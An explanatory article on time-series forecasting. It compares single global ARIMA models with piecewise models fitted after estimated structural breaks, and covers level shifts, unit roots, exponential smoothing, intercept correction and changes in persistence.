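# Forecasting with piecewise ARIMA models: when estimated regime changes reduce prediction error and when one model does better

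## ARIMA models, segments and forecast error

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as monthly unemployment or the daily flow of a river. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are a standard family of statistical models for forecasting such a series from its own past. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, trace the family to Yule, who introduced autoregressive models in 1926, and Slutsky, who added moving averages in 1937. Wold combined the two in 1938. Box and Jenkins popularized these models with a 1970 book, by which time computers could handle the calculations.

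Forecasters usually fit one ARIMA model to the whole history of a series. This works well if the parameters stayed the same throughout, but sometimes they change, for example when a central bank adopts a new inflation target or a statistical office redefines what it counts. A lasting change in the parameters is called a break. A piecewise ARIMA model splits the history at each break and fits a separate model to each segment. Splitting removes misleading data but leaves fewer observations for estimating each model, so forecasts can get better or worse.

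### The three parts of an ARIMA model

An autoregression predicts the current value of a series from earlier values. If $y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, an autoregression of order $p$, or AR($p$), is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is the innovation, the part of the new observation that nobody could have predicted from the past. Innovations average zero, have variance $\sigma^2$ and are uncorrelated with one another. A moving average model of order $q$, or MA($q$), puts recent innovations where the autoregression has recent values:

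$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} .$$

Forecasters normally reserve both equations for stationary series, meaning series whose statistical properties (the mean, the variance, the correlation between neighbouring values) do not depend on when one looks. For an AR(1) this requires $\phi_1$ to lie between −1 and 1. Prices and many economic totals wander or grow, so they fail the condition in their raw form. Differencing often repairs this, by replacing each value with the change since the previous one:

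$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1} .$$

Occasionally a series needs a second round. "Integrated" in the name refers to the reverse operation, adding the changes back up. An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model differences the series $d$ times and then applies both other parts to the result, which now carries the prime:

$$y'_t = c + \phi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y'_{t-p} + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q} + \varepsilon_t .$$

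According to Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models*, the three orders summarize a non-seasonal model almost completely. One must also say whether it has a constant. ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant describes a series that fluctuates around a fixed mean, and ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is the random walk, in which each value equals the last plus an innovation.

An AR(1) with $c = 2$, $\phi_1 = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ has a long-run mean of $2/(1-0.8) = 10$. To forecast the next period, the forecaster sets the future innovation to zero and puts the observed values into the equation. If the latest observation is 13, the one-step forecast is $2 + 0.8 \times 13 = 12.4$. Putting 12.4 back into the equation gives 11.92 for the period after that, and later forecasts move towards 10. If the model has moving average terms, the forecaster also needs the past innovations. These can't be observed, so the forecaster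 uses the model's past errors (the residuals) instead. With $d = 1$, the equation gives a forecast of the next change, which the forecaster adds to the latest observation.

The coefficient 0.8 also determines how long the effect of an innovation lasts. An innovation of 1 raises the next value by 0.8, the one after by 0.64, and the value five periods after the innovation by about 0.33. With a coefficient of 0.3, less than one percent of the innovation would remain after five periods, and in a random walk, where the coefficient is 1, the effect never fades. This property is called persistence, and its usual measure for an AR($p$) model is the sum $\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_p$.

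In practice the forecaster knows neither the orders nor the coefficients. For given orders, software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, that is, it searches for the values that make the observed data most probable. For ARIMA models the result is close to that of least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared residuals. For the orders, OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes a common automatic routine. It settles $d$ first, with repeated KPSS tests, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. It then starts from a handful of simple models and varies $p$ and $q$ one step at a time, looking for the lowest value of the corrected Akaike criterion,

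$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1},$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $T$ the number of observations and $K$ the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ included. The first term rewards fit and the other two charge for parameters. With four parameters the charge is about 8.2 for 200 observations and 10.7 for 20, so a short stretch of data favours a simpler model. The criterion is no help in choosing $d$, because differencing changes the data from which the software computes the likelihood.

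### One model or several

Collect the parameters of an ARIMA model in a list, $\psi = (c, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_p, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_q, \sigma^2)$. The global model applies one list to the entire history:

$$y_t \sim \text{ARIMA}(p,d,q;\ \psi), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T .$$

For the piecewise model, let $T_1 < T_2 < \dots < T_m$ be the break dates, each the last observation before the parameters change, and set $T_0 = 0$ and $T_{m+1} = T$. Segment $j$ runs from the observation after $T_{j-1}$ up to $T_j$, and has its own orders and parameters:

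$$y_t \sim \text{ARIMA}(p_j,d_j,q_j;\ \psi_j), \qquad T_{j-1} < t \le T_j, \quad j = 1, \dots, m+1 .$$

When $m = 0$, there is one segment and the piecewise model reduces to the global one. *Piecewise quantile autoregressive modeling for nonstationary time series* (2016) notes the same for a related class of models. Any element of $\psi$ may change at a break. Davis and Yau list the mean, variance and correlation structure among the features that can change.

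"Global model" has a second meaning in machine learning. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) calls a method global if it estimates its parameters jointly from many series, and local if it treats each series separately. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) uses the terms the same way. Both models defined above are local in this sense, since each is fitted to a single series. In the comparison with piecewise models, "global" refers to time, and a global model is one ARIMA model fitted to the whole history of one series.

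An artificial series of 1,000 observations in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Linear and Non-linear Time Series Models* (2017) shows what a piecewise model implies for forecasting. It has break dates at 400 and 600:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} -0.8\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}, & 1 \le t \le 400 \\ 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, & 401 \le t \le 600 \\ 0.1\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}, & 601 \le t \le 1000 \end{cases}$$

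Suppose the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecaster may use, is observation 1,000. The forecast of observation 1,001 is then $0.1\,y_{1000} - 0.5\,e_{1000}$, where $e_{1000}$ is the latest residual. The coefficients −0.8 and 0.9 appear nowhere in it. The same holds for any piecewise model. For $d = 0$ the one-step forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \hat c_{m+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{p_{m+1}} \hat\phi_{m+1,i}\, y_{T+1-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{q_{m+1}} \hat\theta_{m+1,i}\, e_{T+1-i},$$

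and every estimate on the right carries the index of the last segment.

Earlier segments therefore affect the forecast only through $T_m$, the date of the last break, which determines where the last segment starts. If a forecaster moves the first break in the example from 400 to 380, the two earlier models change but the forecast does not, unless the revision also shifts the estimate of the second break. A piecewise model with six well-chosen segments may describe the past well, but it forecasts as an ordinary ARIMA model with a short estimation window (the stretch of observations used for fitting). It also assumes that the last regime will continue. Makridakis and Hibon point out that the Box–Jenkins method assumes such constancy, and dividing the past into segments does not relax that assumption for the future.

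Choosing between the two models amounts to choosing where the window begins. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, frame the problem this way for an autoregression with one break at a known date $T_1$. The window may begin at any observation $m$ from 1 to $T_1 + 1$ (their $m$ is a starting point, not a number of breaks). Starting at observation 1 gives the full-sample forecast, which ignores the break, and starting at $T_1 + 1$ gives the post-break forecast. Starting points in between include some pre-break data.

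### Where forecast error comes from

Windows can be compared by their mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between outcome and forecast on data not used for fitting. In theoretical work, the MSFE is the expected value $E[(y_{T+1} - \hat y_{T+1})^2]$.

Imagine a forecaster who knows the true parameters of the current regime, and write $f$ for the resulting forecast. Even $f$ misses the outcome, by exactly the next innovation $\varepsilon_{T+1}$. A real forecast misses by that innovation and also by the distance between $\hat y_{T+1}$ and $f$. The next innovation is independent of everything that went into the estimates, so the two errors do not interact and their average squares simply add up. Pesaran and Timmermann derive this sum for autoregressions with a break. The average squared distance from $f$ then splits, like any mean square, into a squared average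 and a variance. For given latest observations,

$$\text{MSFE} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{innovation variance}} + \underbrace{\left(E[\hat y_{T+1}] - f\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\hat y_{T+1})}_{\text{estimation variance}} .$$

The first term is the innovation variance of the regime in force after the break, and it does not depend on the choice of window. Bias arises when the window contains data from an older regime, because the estimates then fall somewhere between the old and new parameters. Estimation variance arises because parameters estimated from a finite sample are slightly wrong, and it shrinks as the window grows.

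In the constant-mean model, let $\sigma^2 = 1$, let the mean rise from 9.5 to 10 after observation 80, and let the history end at observation 100. The full-sample forecast is the average of all 100 values. Its expected value is 9.6, so its squared bias is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Its estimation variance is $1/100$, and its MSFE is 1.17. The post-break forecast averages the last 20 values. It has no bias and an estimation variance of $1/20$, so its MSFE is 1.05. Splitting the sample reduces the MSFE in this example, but if the rise in the mean were small enough, the full-sample forecast would have the lower MSFE.

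Models with more parameters have more estimation variance. For a stationary AR(1) without breaks, Pesaran and Timmermann quote the approximation

$$\text{MSFE} \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{2}{T}\right),$$

so that each of the two coefficients, the constant and $\phi_1$, adds about $\sigma^2/T$. That is an average over all the places where the series might stand at the forecast origin. When the latest observation lies far from the mean, an error in $\phi_1$ does more damage. Conditional on $y_T$, the approximation they give is

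$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right) + \frac{1-\phi_1^2}{T}\left(y_T - \frac{c}{1-\phi_1}\right)^2 .$$

In the earlier example, with a mean of 10 and a latest value of 13, this gives 1.02 for 200 observations and 1.08 for 50. Both formulas are large-sample approximations, so they are less reliable for the short windows that splitting a series produces.

Textbooks often ignore the error that comes from estimating a model's parameters. The Box–Jenkins chapter *Forecasting* assumes the parameters are known exactly, on the ground that errors in them do little harm unless the model is based on few observations. That is reasonable for a long series without breaks, but less so after a break because, as Pesaran and Timmermann stress, the post-break period is typically much shorter than the whole series. If that period is still long, its data can be enough to estimate the model.

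### Fit inside and outside the sample

It is tempting to let the data decide by checking whether the piecewise model fits the history better. It practically always does. Take autoregressions of the same order in every segment, fitted by least squares, and let $S_j(\psi)$ be the sum of squared residuals in segment $j$ under parameters $\psi$. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} \min_{\psi_j} S_j(\psi_j) \;\le\; \min_{\psi} \sum_{j=1}^{m+1} S_j(\psi) .$$

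The left side of the inequality is the piecewise fit and the right side is the global fit. The piecewise model can always match the global fit exactly by using the global parameters in every segment, so letting the parameters vary by segment can lower the sum but never raise it. The inequality therefore holds whether or not a break ever happened.

Adding segments can increase the error on new data even as it reduces the error on the data used for fitting. Suppose a series of 100 observations has a constant mean, innovation variance 1 and no breaks, and an analyst cuts it into $k$ equal segments at dates fixed in advance. Each fitted mean absorbs some of the noise in its own segment, so the average squared residual falls to $1 - k/100$ in expectation. The forecast is the mean of the last $100/k$ observations and has an MSFE of $1 + k/100$. With one segment the two figures are 0.99 and 1.01.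 With twenty they are 0.80 and 1.20, a fifth below and a fifth above the innovation variance. Searching for the cuts that give the best fit widens the gap further.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman present a general bound from machine learning that points the same way. If a forecaster picks one function out of $|\mathcal H|$ candidates using $N$ observations, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

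$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the data used for the choice and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data. Fitting the last of $k$ equal segments by itself replaces $N$ with $N/k$ and stretches the allowance by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The bound presupposes independent observations and errors confined to a fixed range, so for a time series it is a guide to direction more than a source of usable numbers.

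Because a model's fit to past data cannot show how well it will forecast, forecasters either penalize extra parameters, as the AICc does, or measure errors on data held back from the fitting. For time series, the standard way to measure these errors is with a rolling forecast origin. The analyst fits the model to the data up to some date, forecasts the next observation, records the error, moves the origin forward one period and repeats, then averages the squared errors. For a piecewise model, the analyst must also re-estimate the break dates at each origin. Estimating them once from the full record gives the model information that was not available at the earlier origins.

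## Kinds of regime change, and how a single ARIMA model copes with each

A break can ruin a global model's forecasts or barely affect them, depending on which parameter changed and whether the model uses differencing. An ARIMA model with $d = 1$ starts each forecast from recent values and has no fixed mean to return to, so it can adapt to some breaks even if the series is not split.

### Five kinds of break

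A straight-line trend with an autoregression around it is enough to define the main kinds:

$$y_t = \mu + \beta t + x_t, \qquad x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{Var}(\varepsilon_t) = \sigma^2 .$$

A level shift changes $\mu$, as when a company closes a shop and its monthly sales drop and stay lower. A slope break changes $\beta$, as when an economy's long-run growth slows. A break in the autoregressive coefficients changes $\phi$, so the series returns to its trend faster or more slowly. A variance break changes $\sigma^2$, so the typical shock becomes larger or smaller. If $\phi$ moves from below 1 to exactly 1, the order of differencing $d$ changes, and a series that used to return to its trend becomes a random walk. The reverse can also happen. *Forecasting autoregressive time series under changing persistence* (Kruse, 2010) cites studies that report such changes in inflation,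 interest rates, government deficits and real output.

Breaks often affect several parameters at once. The AR(1) from the earlier example, with $c = 2$ and $\phi = 0.8$, has a mean of 10. If $\phi$ falls to 0.7 and $c$ stays at 2, the mean falls to 6.7, so the change in the coefficient also shifts the level. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, likewise expect a fall in a long-run mean to alter the growth rate.

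The mean can also change suddenly or gradually. If $\mu$ jumps by $\delta$, the series shifts by the full amount at once. If the constant $c$ jumps by $(1-\phi)\delta$, the mean eventually shifts by the same amount, but only a share $1-\phi^k$ of the shift occurs in the first $k$ observations. With $\phi = 0.8$, that is about half after three observations and 89 percent after ten. Chevillon (2008) models level shifts the second way in *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*.

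### What can pass for a break

An outlier is a single unusual value, after which the series carries on as before. A few more observations usually show whether a jump was an outlier or a level shift, but the forecaster may have to act before they arrive. Castle and colleagues point out that a break with only one observation behind it looks the same as a measurement error, and that the two call for opposite corrections. Suppose $\phi = 0.8$ and the latest value is higher than expected by $\delta$. If the cause is a recording error, it raises the autoregressive forecast for the next period by $0.8\delta$ and the random walk forecast, which repeats the latest value, by $\delta$. If the mean has risen by $\delta$, the autoregressive forecast is too low by $0.2\delta$ and the random walk forecast is right on average.

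Under gradual drift, the parameters change a little in every period, so there is no break date to find and a piecewise model can only approximate the drift with a series of steps. In one common form of drift, the mean follows a random walk and independent noise is added to it. The resulting series is an ARIMA(0,1,1) process, which a global model can represent exactly without splitting the data. Drift is difficult to tell from a sudden break because a sudden change in a parameter can produce a smooth response in the data, as the example with the constant shows.

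Long memory means that the correlation between distant observations dies out very slowly, roughly as a power of the distance between them and not geometrically as in an AR(1). Level shifts leave a similar trace. Suppose $\mu$ jumps once by $\delta$, and let $w$ be the share of observations after the jump. In a long series without a trend, the sample autocovariance at lag $k$ is approximately

$$\phi^k\gamma_0 + w(1-w)\delta^2, \qquad \gamma_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2},$$

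where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the series around its mean within each regime. The first term fades as $k$ grows and the second does not, so observations far apart appear correlated. Chevillon mentions work by Perron and Qu that connects long memory with regularly occurring breaks.

A unit root is the lookalike that matters most for ARIMA modelling, because the decision to difference depends on it. A series has a unit root if its innovations have permanent effects, as in a random walk. Dividing the autocovariance at lag 1 by the variance gives the coefficient that least squares would find in a global AR(1):

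$$\hat\phi \approx \frac{\phi\gamma_0 + w(1-w)\delta^2}{\gamma_0 + w(1-w)\delta^2} .$$

If the true coefficient is 0.5 and the mean jumps by three standard deviations halfway through, the estimate is about 0.85. A larger jump brings the estimate closer to 1. Software that tests for stationarity before choosing $d$ may well difference such a series, although neither half needs differencing.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that breaks in a trend distort the standard tests in the same way. These tests take the unit root as the null hypothesis, and they fail to reject it when the true process is stationary around a trend with one break, however long the series is. Perron built tests that allow a one-time change in the level or slope of the trend under both hypotheses, and applied them to 14 American macroeconomic series that Nelson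 and Plosser had analysed. With a level shift at the 1929 crash, the new tests rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14. They also rejected it for post-war quarterly output, with a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. On this reading, ordinary fluctuations in the economy fade, and only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

Critics objected that Perron treated the break dates as known. His critical values assume that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who knows the history of the series and picks the most obvious date has in effect searched many dates and kept the most favourable, which requires stricter critical values. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) therefore treats the date as unknown. When econometricians reanalysed Perron's series with an estimated date, they found weaker evidence against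 the unit root in many of the series, but stronger evidence against it in several. Tests with two estimated breaks gave results between these and Perron's. Perron himself made his conclusion conditional on accepting the crash and the slowdown as events from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. A model with a broken trend predicts a return to the current trend line, while a unit-root model forecasts from the series' current level. The section "Evidence from real time series" covers whether a trend with breaks predicts US output better.

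### A jump in the mean

Castle and colleagues regard level shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, meaning forecasts much worse than users expected from the model's record. A model can omit relevant variables and still avoid such failure. As long as every variable keeps its old mean, the omitted terms average zero, and errors on new data are about as large as errors on old data. After a level shift, the errors have the same sign period after period, even if the model was exactly right before.

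The size of these errors is easy to derive for an AR(1) without a trend. Let the mean jump from $\mu$ to $\mu + \delta$ shortly before the forecast origin $T$. A model that keeps the old mean predicts $\mu + \phi(y_T - \mu)$, and the best possible forecast is $\mu + \delta + \phi(y_T - \mu - \delta)$. The difference between them is

$$(1-\phi)\,\delta ,$$

and this bias remains for as long as the model keeps the old mean. At horizon $h$ it is $(1-\phi^h)\delta$, which approaches the full size of the shift. The model predicts a return to a level that no longer exists.

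A random walk forecast contains no mean that could be out of date. Once one observation from the new regime is available, the forecast starts from the new level and the bias is gone. Its error is $y_{T+1} - y_T$, which has variance

$$2\gamma_0(1-\phi) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\phi} .$$

The model with the old mean has an MSFE of $\sigma^2 + (1-\phi)^2\delta^2$. The random walk therefore has the lower MSFE if

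$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\phi} < \sigma^2 + (1-\phi)^2\delta^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2} = \gamma_0 ,$$

that is, if the mean has moved by more than one standard deviation of the series. In the example with $\phi = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the standard deviation is 1.67, so the random walk is better if the mean has moved from 10 to above 11.67 or below 8.33. The threshold is the same at every horizon. At horizon $h$ the two MSFEs are $2\gamma_0(1-\phi^h)$ and $\gamma_0(1-\phi^{2h}) + (1-\phi^h)^2\delta^2$, and comparing them leads back to $\delta^2 > \gamma_0$.

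If the mean moves gradually, the random walk takes longer to catch up and still has a bias of $(1-\phi)\phi^k\delta$ after $k$ new observations. It does not protect against a shift after the forecast origin. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows that in that case, for systems of several variables, models in levels and models in differences have the same bias.

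Forecasters usually refit the global model to the whole history, including the data after the shift, rather than keep the old parameters. The refitted mean lies between the old and new means, and the estimated coefficient is too high, as in the unit-root example. These two errors partly offset each other, because a high coefficient makes the model rely more on the latest value and less on its outdated mean. The table shows one-step results in units of $\gamma_0$ for $\phi = 0.5$ and a jump of three standard deviations, ignoring estimation variance.

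| Forecasting model | MSFE |
|---|---|
| True post-break parameters | 0.75 |
| Global AR(1), refitted, break halfway through the sample | 0.92 |
| Random walk | 1.00 |
| Global AR(1), refitted, 5% of the sample after the break | 1.77 |
| Pre-break parameters | 3.00 |

When half the sample comes from the new regime, the global model's MSFE is only 23 percent higher than with the true parameters, and lower than the random walk's. When only a twentieth of the sample comes from the new regime, the estimated mean has hardly changed and the estimated coefficient has risen only to 0.65, so the MSFE is more than twice the best attainable value. A large break can therefore do much less harm to forecasts if it is old than if it is recent.

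### Exponential smoothing as a compromise

Between a fixed mean and a random walk lies the ARIMA(0,1,1) model without a constant. With $\theta_1 = -(1-\alpha)$ it produces the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\hat y_t, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

Each new observation moves the forecast a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. If the mean jumps by $\delta$, the first new observation removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the bias, the next removes the same fraction of what remains, and after $k$ observations the bias is

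$$\delta(1-\alpha)^k .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, 70 percent of the bias remains after one observation, 34 percent after three and 17 percent after five. A larger $\alpha$ removes the bias faster but lets more noise into the forecast. For a series that fluctuates independently around a constant mean, the MSFE is $2\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. This exceeds the innovation variance $\sigma^2$ by 5 percent for $\alpha = 0.1$ and by 18 percent for $\alpha = 0.3$, and it is twice $\sigma^2$ for $\alpha = 1$, the random walk.

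In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast forecasts recover from a level shift. They used a seasonal ARIMA process to generate panels of 300 monthly series, each with 144 observations. They made a copy of every panel, identical except for one level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation, and forecast the last 18 observations of both versions. Because both versions used the same random numbers, any difference in accuracy came from the shift.

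The experiment compared three methods. The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS automatically selects an exponential smoothing model, which may include trend and seasonal terms. NHITS is a neural network, which received only the latest 18 observations as input. The experiment did not include an ARIMA forecaster, so its results are relevant to global ARIMA models only because those models are closely related to exponential smoothing.

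Error was measured by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average absolute error of the forecasts divided by that of seasonal naive forecasts within the training data. Without a shift, the MASE was 1.012 for seasonal naive, 0.807 for AutoETS and 0.716 for NHITS. The table gives the increase caused by the shift, averaged over five repetitions.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
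|---|---|---|---|
| 72 observations before the origin | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 before | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 after the origin | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |

A shift just before the origin nearly tripled the error of AutoETS, but a shift six observations back raised it by only 19 percent, which fits the geometric decay of the bias. The increase then levelled off at about 9 percent and was no smaller for a shift six years back than for one three years back. Little of the original bias can remain after that long, but the shift may still affect the fitted smoothing weights and make the model react too strongly to ordinary noise. The seasonal naive method and the neural network did not show this lasting increase because their forecasts did not use old data, but their errors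 were larger when the shift was recent.

### The price of differencing when nothing has shifted

If the mean has stayed the same, a random walk forecast gives up useful information. For an AR(1), the ratio of its MSFE to that of the correct model at horizon $h$ is

$$\frac{2\gamma_0(1-\phi^h)}{\gamma_0(1-\phi^{2h})} = \frac{2}{1+\phi^h} .$$

One step ahead, the random walk's mean squared error is higher than the correct forecast's by 5 percent for $\phi = 0.9$, 18 percent for 0.7 and 33 percent for 0.5. At long horizons it approaches twice the correct forecast's for any stationary series, because the correct forecast returns to the mean and the random walk forecast stays at the latest value.

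Kruse found this loss in simulations with 150 observations for fitting and horizons of up to 25 periods. For series with a constant coefficient of 0.7 or 0.5, the random walk's MSFE was nearly twice that of a stationary AR(1). When the series was a random walk, an estimated stationary model did only slightly worse than the random walk forecast. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (2021) similarly concludes, for models with explanatory variables, that random walk forecasts raise the MSFE if there is no break or if it comes too late to be seen, and lower it if the break has already happened.

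A full ARIMA model can avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes from differencing a stationary series. Differencing both sides of a stationary AR(1) equation gives an ARIMA(1,1,1) equation with $\theta_1 = -1$, where the moving average term cancels the differencing. Estimates of $\theta_1$ near $-1$ therefore recover most of the lost accuracy. A random walk model has no moving average term, so it suffers the full loss.

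Makridakis and Hibon blamed differencing for the disappointing record of Box–Jenkins models in forecasting contests. They ran an automatic Box–Jenkins program on all 1,001 series of the 1982 M-Competition and varied how it removed and extrapolated the trend. Four methods that damped the trend, so that predicted growth faded or stopped, consistently beat ordinary differencing. This is evidence more about trends than about shifting means, and it does not show that differencing itself is harmful. Simple exponential smoothing, which is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model and so uses differencing, had beaten the Box–Jenkins models in these contests. The selected models may have done poorly as much because of the trends they project as because of the differencing.

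### Intercept correction

A forecaster who suspects a recent level shift can keep the fitted model and add its latest error to the next forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction. For an AR(1) with fixed parameters the corrected forecast is

$$\underbrace{c + \phi y_T}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(y_T - c - \phi y_{T-1})}_{\text{latest error}} = y_T + \phi(y_T - y_{T-1}) .$$

The constant cancels, so it no longer matters that it was out of date. Differencing the model after estimating it gives the same right-hand side, an equivalence that Castle and colleagues derive for larger systems. If the constant has shifted, the latest error equals $(1-\phi)\delta + \varepsilon_T$. The first term is exactly the missing correction and the second is noise, so the corrected forecast is unbiased but has an error variance of $2\sigma^2$.

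One step ahead, the correction reduces the expected squared error if $(1-\phi)^2\delta^2 > \sigma^2$. With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$, the mean must have moved by more than 5 for the correction to help, compared with 1.67 for the random walk forecast to do so. If the mean has jumped and only one observation has arrived since, the latest error contains the whole of $\delta$, so the corrected forecast overshoots by $\phi\delta$. If the latest observation is instead an outlier, the corrected forecast misses by even more, $(1+\phi)$ times the size of the outlier.

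Averaging the latest $r$ errors reduces the error variance to $\sigma^2(1 + 1/r)$, provided all of them come from after the break. Averaging four errors lowers the threshold in the example from 5 to 2.5. The noise is a greater problem at longer horizons. Clements and Hendry show that adding the latest error at every step keeps the forecasts unbiased after a one-time shift in the constant, but more than doubles their variance. With $\phi = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error variance four steps ahead rises from 2.3 to 11.0.

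They tested corrections on British wages, prices and unemployment. One model, estimated on data up to the end of 1979, pulled the variables back towards an estimated long-run relationship, much as a stationary autoregression pulls a series back to its mean. That relationship appears to have changed during the 1980s. The model's one-step forecasts of quarterly wage growth were on average 0.8 percentage points too high, while actual growth averaged about 2 percent. Twelve quarters ahead, its combined MSFE for the three variables was over 40 percent higher than that of a model in differences.

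Corrections based on the average of the latest four errors made the long-run model better than the differenced one at horizons up to ten quarters. Corrections based on a single error worked less well at long horizons. At twelve quarters, they cut the average over-prediction of wages from 8.9 to 3.2 percent but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 3.7 to 12.2 percent. Together, these figures imply that the root mean squared error rose from about 9.6 to about 12.6 percent.

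British output in the 2008 recession is a case closer to a global ARIMA model. Castle and colleagues fitted an autoregression to annual growth up to the end of 2007 and made one-step forecasts for the next 14 quarters. Its root mean squared error was 1.65 percentage points. The intercept correction reduced this to 0.98 and almost eliminated the bias. A random walk was only slightly better than the uncorrected autoregression, at 1.61, probably because year-on-year growth fell over several quarters and the random walk, unlike the corrected model, does not extrapolate such a movement. An autoregression that allowed for shifts before 2008 had an error of 1.38, so modelling earlier breaks helped somewhat but did not account for the new one.

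Unemployment did not shift in the same way. For 2009 to 2014, correction raised the root mean squared error of a two-variable autoregression from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points, and the error of a model with a long-run relationship from 1.08 to 1.37. Six annual forecasts are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the increase in error agrees with the theory. In 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when the unemployment rate did shift, adaptive methods gave the best forecasts.

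### Changes of slope and variance

A change of slope in a series is a level shift in its differences, so the results for a change in mean also apply here. Take a random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \beta + \varepsilon_t$, and let the drift change by $\eta$. A model that keeps the old drift has a bias of size $h|\eta|$ at horizon $h$. Differencing once more removes the drift, so the forecast repeats the latest change at every step. This forecast is unbiased once a change from the new regime is available, but it treats the latest innovation as part of the drift, which adds $h^2\sigma^2$ to the error variance at horizon $h$. The second difference therefore reduces mean squared error only if $|\eta|$ exceeds $\sigma$. Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, attributes the practical success of twice-differenced forecasts to this exchange of lower bias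 for higher variance.

Changes in drift are often too small to make second differencing worthwhile. Suppose quarterly growth slows from 1.0 to 0.5 percent and the innovations have a standard deviation of 1 percent. The slowdown then adds 0.25 to the old model's one-step MSFE, while second differencing adds 1. Using an average of several recent changes as the new drift gives a less noisy forecast, and Castle and colleagues propose methods of this kind. A global model with $d = 0$ and a straight-line trend does much worse, since the distance between the old line and the series grows by $\eta$ every period.

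A variance break does not bias the point forecasts. Its immediate effect is to make the prediction intervals too narrow or too wide. If the standard deviation of the innovations doubles and the model keeps the old value, its 95 percent intervals contain the outcome only about 67 percent of the time. A variance break also affects the choice of window, as "When using only post-break data lowers forecast error" explains.

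### Changes of persistence

When only $\phi$ changes, and the mean stays where it was, the forecast errors still average zero. A model that uses $\phi_1$ when the true coefficient is now $\phi_2$ errs by $(\phi_2 - \phi_1)(y_T - \mu)$ in addition to the next innovation. This error is positive about as often as negative, depending on which side of the mean the series stands. Castle and colleagues therefore class such breaks as less dangerous than level shifts. But zero bias does not imply a small MSFE, which rises to

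$$\sigma^2 + (\phi_2-\phi_1)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi_2^2} .$$

Kruse simulated series of 150 observations with a constant mean of zero. In each setting the autoregressive coefficient changed once, at a random date between 30 and 70 percent of the way through the sample, and the experiment had 5,000 repetitions. When the coefficient fell, fitting only the data after an estimated break brought large gains for a break that doesn't change the mean. The MSFE was around 35 percent lower than that of a stationary AR(1) fitted to the whole sample when the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.5, and around 25 percent lower when it fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

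The results were very different when persistence rose. When the coefficient rose from 0.5 to 0.9, no method beat the AR(1) fitted to the whole sample. When it rose from 0.5 to 1, the random walk forecast was best, and ignoring the break increased forecast error by only about 12.5 percent. But for a smaller rise, from 0.7 to 0.9, methods that allowed for the break did best.

Much of this asymmetry comes from how least squares combines the two regimes. In an AR(1) without a constant, the global estimate is an average of the two segments' estimates, weighted by their sums of squared values. A more persistent series varies more around its mean, so it receives more weight. If half the sample has a coefficient of 0.9 and half has 0.5, the global estimate is about 0.82, whichever half came first. The error in this estimate adds 3 percent to the one-step MSFE if the current coefficient is 0.9, and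 14 percent if it is 0.5. A global model therefore loses less accuracy when persistence has risen than when it has fallen.

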